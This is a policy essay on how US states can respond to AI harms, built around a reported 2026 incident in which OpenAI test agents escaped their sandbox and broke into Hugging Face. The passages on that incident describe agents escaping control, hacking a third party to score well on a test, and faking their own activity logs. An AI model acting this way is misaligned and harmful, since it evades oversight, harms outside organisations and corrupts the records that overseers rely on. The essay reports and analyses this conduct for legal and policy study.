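In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking and ran the tests in an isolated environment. The agents escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find material that would help them do well in the test. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. It announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its own agents were responsible.

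In early August, fifteen state attorneys general, led by Brenna Bird of Iowa, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They told the company to preserve all material "relating in any way" to the break-in, the legal news service MLex (2026) reported. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* also lists the coalition's demands that OpenAI protect employees who reported unlawful or harmful conduct and stop the tests until it could show they were safe.

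A letter cannot force a company to stop testing, but the demand to preserve records had some force because courts can penalise a company that destroys evidence when it has reason to expect a lawsuit. The attorneys general named consumer protection and data privacy statutes that their offices already enforced. Alabama followed with a subpoena on 24 August. Its investigators wanted to know whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection law, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). California opened its own investigation and sued on 16 November, less than four months after OpenAI said that its agents were responsible.

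### What general law lets a state do

An attorney general can investigate a company before knowing which law it has broken, or whether it has broken any. Attorneys general in most states can demand documents and testimony from a business without first filing a lawsuit. In a 1950 case about the Federal Trade Commission, the US Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate simply to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law. California's courts have applied the same reasoning to state subpoenas. This power to investigate is probably the most useful one a state has against a harm that nobody understands. But a company can withhold material, and the attorney general then has to ask a judge to order compliance.

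Once investigators have some facts, the state can use two old and very broad kinds of law. Every state prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. California's Unfair Competition Law covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business act, and the word "unfair" lets the state challenge conduct that no other statute forbids. Deception is often the easiest claim to bring against an AI company. If a company promised constant monitoring and did not provide it, a court can hold it liable without deciding how safe an AI model should be.

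A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to, such as health or safety. Officials once used public nuisance law mainly against blocked roads and polluted rivers. Its usual remedy is abatement, a court order to remove the danger, so a state can use it to prevent future incidents as well as punish past ones.

Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends. California cities and counties used it against makers of lead paint in a case that began in 2000 and ended in 2019, when three companies agreed to pay $305 million. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. A state that relies on nuisance law against an AI company may therefore wait many years and then lose.

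General law also has trouble with the first occurrence of a new harm. A negligence claim depends on whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the danger. California's Supreme Court held in a 1991 asbestos case that a manufacturer must warn only of risks that were known or knowable at the time. In the lead paint case, the appeal court required proof that the companies knew of the hazard when they promoted the paint. A company can often escape liability for a harm that nobody could have foreseen, which is the kind of harm that worried Furlong. That defence will be much harder to use the second time. The state could still ask a court to stop the conduct, but the first victims might recover nothing.

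### Wyeth v. Levine

Even so, the Supreme Court has credited lawsuits under state law with exposing dangers that regulators miss. Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, lost an arm to gangrene after a clinician injected the anti-nausea drug Phenergan by a risky method. She sued its maker, Wyeth, under Vermont law, arguing that the label should have given a stronger warning. Wyeth replied that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the label, so federal law preempted her claim. In Wyeth v. Levine (2009), the court rejected this defence by six votes to three.

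Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, and that manufacturers knew more about their products, especially as new risks appeared after a drug went on sale. He added that state lawsuits "uncover unknown drug hazards" and give manufacturers a reason to disclose risks promptly. An injured person wants to know what caused the injury, and a court can make the company hand over its records. A company that expects to pay damages also has a reason to look for the danger first.

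The comparison with AI holds in one respect, because a frontier developer knows far more about its models than any agency does. But the hazard in Levine's case was known. The label already mentioned gangrene, and the trial record included about twenty earlier cases that had ended in amputation. Her lawsuit made a company pay for a danger it knew about, so it is not an example of what the court said such suits can do about unknown hazards.

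Wyeth v. Levine also gives the states little protection against a ban like the moratorium. One of the majority's reasons was that Congress had never expressly barred lawsuits over prescription drugs, though it had barred them for some medical devices. If Congress explicitly bars state action, a court will consider what the ban covers, however useful state lawsuits may be. Justice Samuel Alito's dissent raised another objection that also applies to AI. It argued that a jury is badly placed to weigh a product's risks against its benefits, because it sees the patient a drug injured but none of the patients the drug helped.

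### What California alleges

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls, and that in the weeks before the attack it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report on the break-in that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

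Bonta writes in the complaint that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The public knows this figure only through Bonta's account. Some of these episodes may have been trivial, and others as serious as the break-in. Bonta says he cannot tell how serious the problem is because OpenAI has "thwarted" his investigation. He alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

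OpenAI denies hiding anything. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), its spokesperson said that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. The company promised to keep working with Bonta's office, but complained that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. That complaint has some basis, since Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed break-ins, but it does not address the allegation that OpenAI misled the public.

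OpenAI voluntarily disclosed a substantial amount, but it set the limits. The independent investigators, from METR and another research group, Redwood Research, could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had detected something irregular in May. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded, Mission Local reports. A state investigator does not have to accept such terms. But if Bonta's account is right, his subpoenas have so far produced less detail about the break-in than OpenAI gave the investigators it chose.

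The state is asking the court for an order against unfair practices, repayment of money that people lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But courts can count violations in other ways. California won about $302 million from Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants because judges counted a very large number of misleading marketing communications as separate violations. An order that changed how OpenAI runs its tests would probably affect the company more than either sum.

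General law also lets private parties sue. A public-interest law nonprofit has brought its own case over the break-in in California, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

### What the disclosure laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires AI companies to report certain incidents. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025, and the state later amended it to resemble SB 53 closely.

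| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | Same |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
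| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow its own plan for managing catastrophic risk, but does not set a safety standard. The plan must describe how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, protects its models from theft, uses outside assessors and handles risks from models that only its own staff use. Before or at each release, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. It may not make materially false statements about any of this. Violations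 can cost up to $1 million each, CalMatters (2025) reports.

This design adapts fairly well to change, because a company can add a new danger to its plan without waiting for the legislature. But it depends heavily on the company, which breaks no rule by leaving out a danger it never thought of. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model. OpenAI disputed this, and Bonta's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The watchdog's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the law amounted to adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it.

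SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" in more detail. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
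- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

An unlisted harm can fall outside this definition in several ways. The word "foreseeable" excludes harms that nobody could have foreseen. The single-incident requirement excludes harms that build up slowly or affect people one at a time, such as a hundred separate suicides to which a chatbot contributed. The last item on the list is the broadest because it covers any way a model might escape control, including ways nobody has imagined, but it applies only when the possible damage is enormous.

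The law's protection for employees who report dangers has a similar limit. Employees can report a breach of SB 53 itself, but if a danger breaks no law, they are protected for reporting it only when it is a catastrophic risk. The protection also covers only staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety incidents, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear who they are. An engineer who noticed something strange and harmful that was not on the list could not be sure of protection.

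### Why SB 53 did not require a report

The agents that broke into Hugging Face carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and escaped their developer's control, both of which are on SB 53's list. But California officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the incident. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

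Companies must report only "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds. Three require actual harm: death or bodily injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, death or bodily injury after a loss of control, or damage on the catastrophic scale. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

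Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, ask whether the break-in fits the fourth category. They think the agents may have deceived OpenAI, but in July they had no public evidence that the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They are most doubtful that the break-in showed a material increase in catastrophic risk, because it injured nobody and did limited financial damage. They conclude that the law arguably did not apply.

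The broadcaster KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports them. The exclusion covers only a test designed to bring out deception against the developer, whereas OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack.

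The case for a duty to report grew stronger after Snow spoke. Later in August the METR investigators found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks much more like deception. OpenAI could still argue that the break-in did not show a material increase in catastrophic risk.

It is unclear from public accounts whether OpenAI sent California a report anyway. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, so an outsider could not obtain one. OpenAI did announce the incident itself, after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

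California's legislators had therefore foreseen this kind of event and described it correctly, but they set the damage threshold so high that the first clear example did not count. That is an argument against writing detailed rules early. It also shows that a reporting rule can fail in a way that is easy to fix if the state still has the power to amend it.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, says the break-in would have been reportable under SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. He has some grounds for this, because SB 1047 would have covered certain incidents that raised the risk of critical harm even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the risk had risen, much as it can under SB 53. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits, which might have found the weak monitoring sooner.

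### How to write a rule for the unexpected

OpenAI once opposed SB 53, but on 21 August it asked California to strengthen the law. It proposed that the law cover models still in training or evaluation, and that developers monitor those models for serious incidents. The company defined these incidents as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

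This definition fits the Hugging Face break-in almost exactly but covers little else. It would not obviously cover an agent that destroyed data without reading it, or one that took over a public website, as OpenAI's agents did with the German wiki. If California adopted it without broader language, the legislature would again be describing only the most recent unexpected harm.

Arnold and Llerena propose a different test, under which companies would report whatever is most likely to change what the government or the public believes about AI risk. This includes results that are unexpected, that show advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, or that reveal a security failure. An agency could refine the rule as it learned more, and investigators could follow up on serious incidents. Requiring companies to report unexpected results solves the problem of the fixed list, because a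 legislature can ask about a harm without first describing it.

Such a rule is vague. A model behaves unexpectedly in small ways every day, and a company facing a $1 million penalty might report everything or argue that nothing surprised it. Arnold and Llerena would deal with this partly by keeping the reports short and confidential and letting companies file most of them at fixed intervals. They would use narrower categories for more demanding disclosures. Their proposal is sensible, but it needs officials who can tell an important surprise from a trivial one.

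### How long a new statute takes

State laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or romantic partner, are the best recent example of states legislating after an AI harm appeared. In March 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a companion chatbot. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after long exchanges with a chatbot on the Character.AI service, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. New York's governor signed a law on companion chatbots in May 2025, and California's signed SB 243 that October.

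| Months from | New York law signed | New York law in force | California law signed | California law in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Belgian report, March 2023 | 25 | 31 | 30½ | 33 |
| Garcia's lawsuit, October 2024 | 6½ | 12½ | 12 | 14 |

New York requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring the user to crisis services. They must also remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. California has similar duties, with extra protection for users whom the operator knows to be children, and it lets an injured person sue. From July 2027, California will also require operators to report each year to the state's suicide prevention office. Congress had passed no law on companion chatbots when either state acted.

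New York acted quickly if measured from Garcia's lawsuit, which made the danger widely known in the United States, but less quickly if measured from the Belgian report. Few American legislators are likely to have read that report, and one death in another country would rarely lead to a law. But even New York's law took a year to come into force, and a frontier developer may release several generations of models in that time.

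The harm was also unusually easy to legislate about, so these two laws probably show close to the best that states can do. The victims were identified and their parents were grieving, their conversations survived as evidence, and the remedy was fairly obvious. A danger that spread through hospital software or financial markets might take much longer to notice, and legislators might not agree on what had caused it.

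General law was also in use during the same months. Garcia sued for negligence and for a defective product, and a federal judge allowed most of her claims to go ahead in May 2025, the month New York signed its statute. In September, *Too Much Chatter?* (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2025) described how Bonta and Delaware's attorney general met OpenAI and wrote to its board about chatbots and children. The attorneys general had unusual leverage because OpenAI needed their cooperation to restructure as a business. A state without that leverage would have had only its consumer protection law until its legislature acted.

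If the House version of the moratorium had become law in July 2025, neither state could have enforced its chatbot rules against companies. Garcia's lawsuit would probably have survived, but the country would have lost a routine duty to look out for users in danger, which applies before anyone is hurt.

### Whether existing law is enough

Someone who agrees with Frazier and Thierer could cite the Hugging Face case to argue that California would have lost very little under the moratorium on AI-specific laws. When AI agents attacked an outside company, the AI-specific law did not require a report. The attorneys general turned to consumer protection, privacy and nuisance law, which the moratorium's exemption might have left in place. Those laws apply without listing AI risks, and Bonta could use them without a vote in the legislature. He had already told businesses in two advisories in early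 2025 that existing law applied to AI, as his office noted later that year.

Bonta also helps them by calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", which makes it a poor example of a harm that nobody could describe. He has a legal reason to write this, since foreseeability makes OpenAI look more culpable and supports the claim that its assurances were misleading. But researchers had in fact been warning for years about agents that escape their tests. The case shows that a state can respond to a harm that no law describes, but Furlong's argument needs more than that.

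The case for relying on existing law assumes that somebody will discover the harm. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, and OpenAI chose to explain it. General law required neither company to tell California about the agents' escape, and a less alert victim might never have noticed the intrusion. Anthropic had complete records and still took seven months to find a break-in by one of its own models. An attorney general cannot send a subpoena about an incident that nobody has mentioned, and a lawsuit filed four months later does not help the first victim.

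After the Hugging Face break-in, a court could still order repayment and better safeguards. For a harm as severe as an epidemic, a lawsuit four months later would be nearly useless, and the states would need the kind of reporting rules that the moratorium would have blocked.

General law could also fail to cover a harm. A judge might decide that a failed internal test is not a business practice, or that one break-in is not a public nuisance. A state could normally respond by changing the law, but under the moratorium it could do so only through a criminal penalty or a rule that applied equally to software without AI. Even if existing law is enough for most harms, that may be a bad reason for states to give up the power to add to it.

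In the earlier illustrative calculation, keeping state power was worth less if general law would have prevented part of the loss anyway. The break-in suggests that general law can provide much of the punishment and repair. AI-specific laws could add mainly early information, but in July 2026 California's law, as written, did not provide it.

### Staff, expertise and reach

California is better prepared than most states, but it is still building the basic capacity to oversee AI. Hu and Dastin (2026), in *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, reported in February that Attorney General Bonta was setting up an AI oversight unit. The legislature was then considering a bill to make his office develop AI expertise. The agency that receives SB 53 reports mainly handles wildfires, earthquakes and other emergencies, so it has had to learn a new field.

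*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and twelve co-authors (2026), treats SB 53 as a first step that should produce evidence for later laws. It concludes that California still needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The contributors' job moves also illustrate the shortage of experts. By the time the report appeared, one had joined the state's emergency office, another had gone to Anthropic and a third to OpenAI. The state recruits from the same small group as the companies it oversees and usually pays much less.

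States with fewer resources can work together. An attorney general who joins a group of fifteen states can share documents, lawyers and expert witnesses with the others. States can also hire outside law firms and pay them from the money recovered, as many did in the opioid cases. These arrangements make a lawsuit more realistic for a small state, but they do not give it people who can read a model's logs.

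Arnold and Llerena expect the federal government to take the lead on the most dangerous systems, since states "will often lack the resources, expertise, and political legitimacy" to deal with national security. They want states to share what they learn with federal officials. Some state laws restrict this sharing, so a warning could stop at an agency in Illinois that has little power to act on it.

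A state also has less power over a company based elsewhere. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, so California's courts clearly have authority over it. A court in another state generally needs a connection between the claim and what OpenAI did in that state. Alabama can probably investigate whether OpenAI misled customers in Alabama, but it would have more trouble challenging a test that OpenAI ran elsewhere and that damaged a company outside Alabama. If OpenAI refused to hand over documents kept in California, Alabama might need help from a California court.

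The third premise is therefore much stronger for California than for the other 49 states. Anthropic, Google and Meta also have their headquarters there, so one attorney general can reach most of the leading American developers directly. The other states benefit when California's work goes well but have no say in which cases it brings.

Even California can do little about a developer with no offices or assets in the United States. It could win a judgment against a Chinese company and never collect it. It also could not recall a model that its developer had published for anyone to download, since copies would remain on computers around the world. Wiener told Mission Local that countless such models were already available, many of them from overseas.

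## What happened when states acted early on poorly understood risks

States have sometimes acted on a poorly understood risk before Congress did, or gone further than Congress had. Economists have measured the effect in two cases: abusive mortgage lending in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, and the theft of personal data from companies. The most instructive case on AI itself is Colorado, which passed a broad law in 2024 and replaced it two years later, before the original took effect.

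### Predatory lending

Predatory lending means making loans on abusive terms, often to people who cannot repay them. Congress restricted it in 1994, but only for the most expensive loans, which made up about 1% of subprime mortgages (mortgages to borrowers with weak credit). North Carolina passed the first comprehensive state law in 1999. *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2015) reports that twenty states and the District of Columbia had such laws by January 2007. Among other things, the laws limited prepayment penalties, which are fees for paying off a loan early that make it costly to get out of a bad one.

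In February 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal agency that supervises national banks, exempted those banks and their subsidiaries from most state laws on mortgage terms. Independent mortgage companies still had to obey those laws. Contract, tort and criminal law still applied to the national banks. They were therefore in much the same position as AI companies would have been under the moratorium if courts had broadly interpreted its exception for generally applicable laws.

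Ding, Quercia and colleagues (2010), in *The Preemption Effect*, treated the exemption as a natural experiment. They followed about 1.1 million mortgages made between 2002 and 2006 and recorded which fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008. They compared national banks' loans in states with strict laws to national banks' loans elsewhere, before and after the exemption. Because the housing market was changing at the same time, they used the independent companies' loans to estimate what would have happened anyway, and attributed any greater deterioration in the national banks' loans to preemption. They also controlled for credit scores, house prices and local unemployment.

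Before the exemption, the odds of default on a national bank's fixed-rate refinancing loan were 35% lower in states with a strict law than in states without one. Afterwards, they were only 14% lower. After adjusting for market trends, Ding and colleagues estimated that preemption raised the odds of default on these loans by about 20%. They found almost no effect on adjustable-rate refinancing and none on loans to buy a home. Many of the state laws were stricter about refinancing than about purchases, which may explain why they found no effect on purchase loans, but not why they found so little on adjustable-rate refinancing.

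The study's sample covers only loans that lenders had sold to investors and that were still outstanding in December 2006, so it misses loans that had already failed. JPMorgan Chase and HSBC also moved to national charters after the exemption, and national banks bought independent mortgage companies. Part of the measured change may therefore come from risky lenders becoming national banks rather than from existing national banks lowering their standards. Ding and colleagues published a version of the study in 2012 as *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws*.

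Di Maggio and colleagues studied the terms of about 7 million loans. They compared national banks with other lenders in the same county and month, so that swings in local demand would affect both groups. In a second test they added states without predatory-lending laws, where the exemption should have changed little. In the 2015 draft, national banks' loans became about 14 percentage points more likely than other lenders' loans to carry a prepayment penalty. This is a large change, given that about 30% of all loans in the sample had such a penalty.

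The draft also reports that where national banks had a large market share, competitors still bound by state law responded by making more loans with risky features that the law allowed, such as interest-only payments, and that those lenders' loans defaulted more often. If that is right, Ding and colleagues' 20% estimate is probably too low, because preemption had also made their comparison group riskier. The published version, *Partial deregulation and competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2019), keeps the findings on prepayment penalties and competitors, but its abstract makes narrower claims and no longer refers to a race to the bottom.

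There is strong evidence that preemption changed what national banks offered, fair evidence that it raised defaults on one type of loan, and weak evidence that it did much to cause the financial crisis. The 2015 draft attributes only about 10% of the growth in predatory loan features to the direct effect of the exemption. The Heritage Foundation (2017) argues that deregulation was not to blame and that government policies distorted the decisions of lenders and borrowers. Most of that argument is compatible with both studies.

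Neither study shows that the state laws did more good than harm. Earlier research cited in the 2015 draft found that the laws reduced subprime lending, and some of the people who could no longer borrow would presumably have repaid. A supporter of the exemption can also point out that strict state laws had not made the independent companies safe. Those companies stayed under state law throughout and had higher default rates than national banks on every type of loan.

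The states also did not foresee the crisis. They acted against an abuse that Congress had already identified, and few legislators in 1999 were thinking about the collapse of investment banks. But the terms that hurt individual borrowers also made loans more likely to fail, so laws written to protect borrowers gave some protection against the crisis too. A simple duty, such as checking that a borrower can repay, may be useful in circumstances that legislators never considered. This is the best support the mortgage case offers for legislating early. The case also counts against relying on general law alone, since lending became riskier after 2004 even though contract and tort law remained available.

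### Data-breach notification

In 2002 California passed the first law requiring organisations to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. The law owed little to foresight. Joe Simitian, one of the legislators who introduced it, later credited "a spelling error, an afterthought, an unrelated concern with digital signatures" and several other accidents. He had also wanted a bill that was likely to pass. A draft of *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* by Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti uses this story to show that the severity of identity theft in a state had little to do with when it passed a law.

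The law soon proved useful outside California. In 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint, which had sold personal records to criminals posing as legitimate customers, at first notified only Californians, because only their state required notice. Attorneys general elsewhere demanded the same for their residents, and the company agreed. By the end of 2009, 45 states had notification laws, and by 2018 all 50 did. Congress required notice only in particular fields, such as health care.

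Romanosky and colleagues used identity-theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 to compare changes in states that had just adopted a data breach disclosure law with changes in states that had not. The published version (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) reports an average reduction in identity theft of 6.1%. The fuller draft reports 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%.

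There are several reasons not to rely heavily on this figure. Romanosky and colleagues found no statistically significant effect in an earlier version presented in June 2008, according to iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?*. In the later draft, the effect is clear when they model percentage changes but only marginal when they model complaints per 100,000 people. It appears a year after a law takes effect, but not after six or eighteen months. Stricter laws did no better than weaker ones.

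The size of the effect is also a little suspicious. The complaints covered all identity theft, but according to the draft, breaches caused at most about 30% of the cases with a known origin. For the total to fall by 5.7%, theft resulting from breaches would have had to fall by about 19% or more. That is a lot to expect from notification letters, which 44% of identity-theft victims in one survey had ignored. Better security at companies could account for some of the drop. But economists who counted breaches directly found no decrease after states passed these laws, though such counts are hard to interpret because the laws also expose breaches that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

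*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) examines the provisions of these laws separately. It compares each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of states that had not adopted it and whose earlier complaints had followed a similar trend.

| Provision | Average change in identity-theft reports |
|---|---|
| A first law requiring notice to the people affected | −5.6% |
| Notice to a state regulator as well | −9.6% |
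| Notice to credit reporting agencies as well | −7.7% |
| A fixed deadline for notice | −9.3% |
| Coverage of encrypted data | −11.5% |
| A right for consumers to sue | −3.4% |
| Notice required even if the company finds little risk of harm | +4.9% |

These are averages, and reports rose in some states after they adopted provisions that worked elsewhere. Twenty years of complaints is also a short record for this method. Still, the pattern suggests that states improved on California's idea by adding to it. If Congress had made the basic notice law a federal ceiling in 2005, states could not have tried the provisions that seem to have worked best. Kesari therefore favours a federal floor (a national minimum that states may exceed). But his last result shows that a stricter law can do worse, perhaps because people stop paying attention when they receive too many warnings.

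### Whether states learn from one another

States that experiment in this way are usually called laboratories, a term that comes from Justice Louis Brandeis. In 1932 the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a licence to sell ice. Brandeis dissented, writing that "a single courageous State may, if its citizens choose, serve as a laboratory" and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". The claim that other states face no risk fails when one state's rule changes a product that people use everywhere. Economists and legal scholars have mostly questioned whether states have enough reason to experiment.

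In *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980), Susan Rose-Ackerman argued that states often do not experiment. A politician who tries something new takes the blame if it fails, but if it succeeds, every other state can copy it without taking the risk. Each state therefore has a reason to wait for another to go first, and the country gets fewer experiments than it should. Brian Galle and Joseph Leahy, in *Laboratories of Democracy?* (2009), examined when this free-riding is likely to be serious. It matters less if going first has its own advantages, such as attention for an ambitious governor, or if a policy is hard to copy.

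The spread of breach notification laws gives the theory some support. California's law took effect in 2003, and no other state had one in force until 2005. But by the end of 2007, 36 states had laws in force, although nobody had yet shown that they worked. Nine more joined in the next two years, even though the 2008 version of the study by Romanosky and colleagues had found no significant effect. The political scientist Jack Walker wrote in 1969 that once enough states have a programme, legislators find it hard to resist "even the weakest kinds of demands" for it. Breach notification turned out to be at least harmless and probably useful, but a bad law could spread in the same way.

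In *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (2015), Steven Callander and Bård Harstad model states that want different things, each choosing a policy and whether to spend effort testing it. A state that expects others to free-ride on its tests can discourage them by choosing a policy that suits only itself. The others then have to run their own tests, but states learn less from one another. In the model, the country would do best if states tested more similar policies.

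Callander and Harstad propose that the central government let the states experiment first and then impose one policy on all of them. A state that expects the national rule to follow the most successful experiment has a reason to test a policy other states could accept, because that policy might become the national one. Preemption can therefore improve state experiments, provided that it comes after them and rewards what worked. The moratorium would have reversed that order by stopping the experiments for ten years, with no commitment to adopt anything from them. Winter and Bullock's advice to preempt only the state laws that prove needlessly burdensome is closer to Callander and Harstad's model.

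The volume of state AI bills does not refute any of these critics. Filing a bill is easy, and bills that copy one another do not test different policies. Learning from state laws also requires someone to measure their results. The studies of data breaches and lending relied on complaints that the Federal Trade Commission collected and on mortgage records that federal law required lenders to file. These national data let researchers compare states with different laws. California keeps reports under SB 53 confidential, so researchers could not easily make such a comparison for AI incidents, even if many states required companies to report them.

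### The Colorado AI Act

Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, was the country's first comprehensive state law on AI. It applied to "high-risk" systems, those with a substantial role in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. It would have required companies using these systems to take reasonable care against discrimination, run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact every year. Mondaq's *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (2026) ranks the last two requirements among the act's most burdensome.

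The people responsible for Colorado's 2024 AI law had doubts about it from the start. Governor Jared Polis, who a year later supported a federal pause on state AI laws, signed it but asked the legislature to revise it before it took effect, according to the National Law Review (2026). Within a month, Polis, Attorney General Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, had publicly promised changes because they were concerned that the paperwork would fall on small companies that only used AI made by others. Rodriguez, by then the Senate majority leader, told a reporter in 2026 that the act had been "pretty aggressive" and that he was perhaps "a little bit ahead of my time" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

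Agreeing on the changes took much longer. The legislature tried for two years, over three sessions, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Meanwhile, it moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to stop the act. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. Weiser said he would not enforce the original act that summer while its replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026).

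The replacement, SB 26-189, passed on 9 May, and Polis signed it five days later. It covers automated tools that process personal data and materially influence important decisions about people. Companies must tell people that they use such a tool, explain adverse decisions, correct wrong data and offer meaningful human review. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the act has no general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The act also drops the yearly assessments and risk-management programmes.

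Even this narrower law was still contested late in the year. Weiser's office published revised draft rules on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least a year to comply after the final rules appeared. The office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". The privacy group EPIC and two allies wanted stronger rules. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that xAI's lawsuit was still going on in October. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) reported in *A view from DC* that, as of 20 November, the replacement was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. No company had yet had to obey either version, more than two and a half years after Colorado passed its first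 AI act.

Colorado's experience shows that an early law can be poorly drafted and that a state can correct it. The original act was poorly drafted, since its own sponsor and the governor who signed it wanted it changed. This counts against detailed early laws in general, because the act addressed algorithmic discrimination, which researchers had studied for years. If legislators struggled to write workable procedures for that harm, they would probably do worse with one nobody had described.

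The state corrected the act without waiting for Congress, which supports keeping state power. But the correction was easier than it would usually be, because legislators had set the original starting date well over a year ahead and could rewrite the act before anyone depended on it. The distant date also left residents without the act's protection in the meantime, and companies that prepared for the original act spent money on duties that the rewrite removed.

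It is less clear that the legislature was right to drop the duty of care. DLA Piper describes the change as pulling back, while PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes a shift from regulating the technology to regulating its effects on people. Legislators were responding to real problems with the act, but also to industry complaints, a lawsuit and the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws. The duty never applied to anyone, so there is no evidence of whether it would have reduced discrimination or what it would have cost.

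### How far lending and data breaches resemble AI

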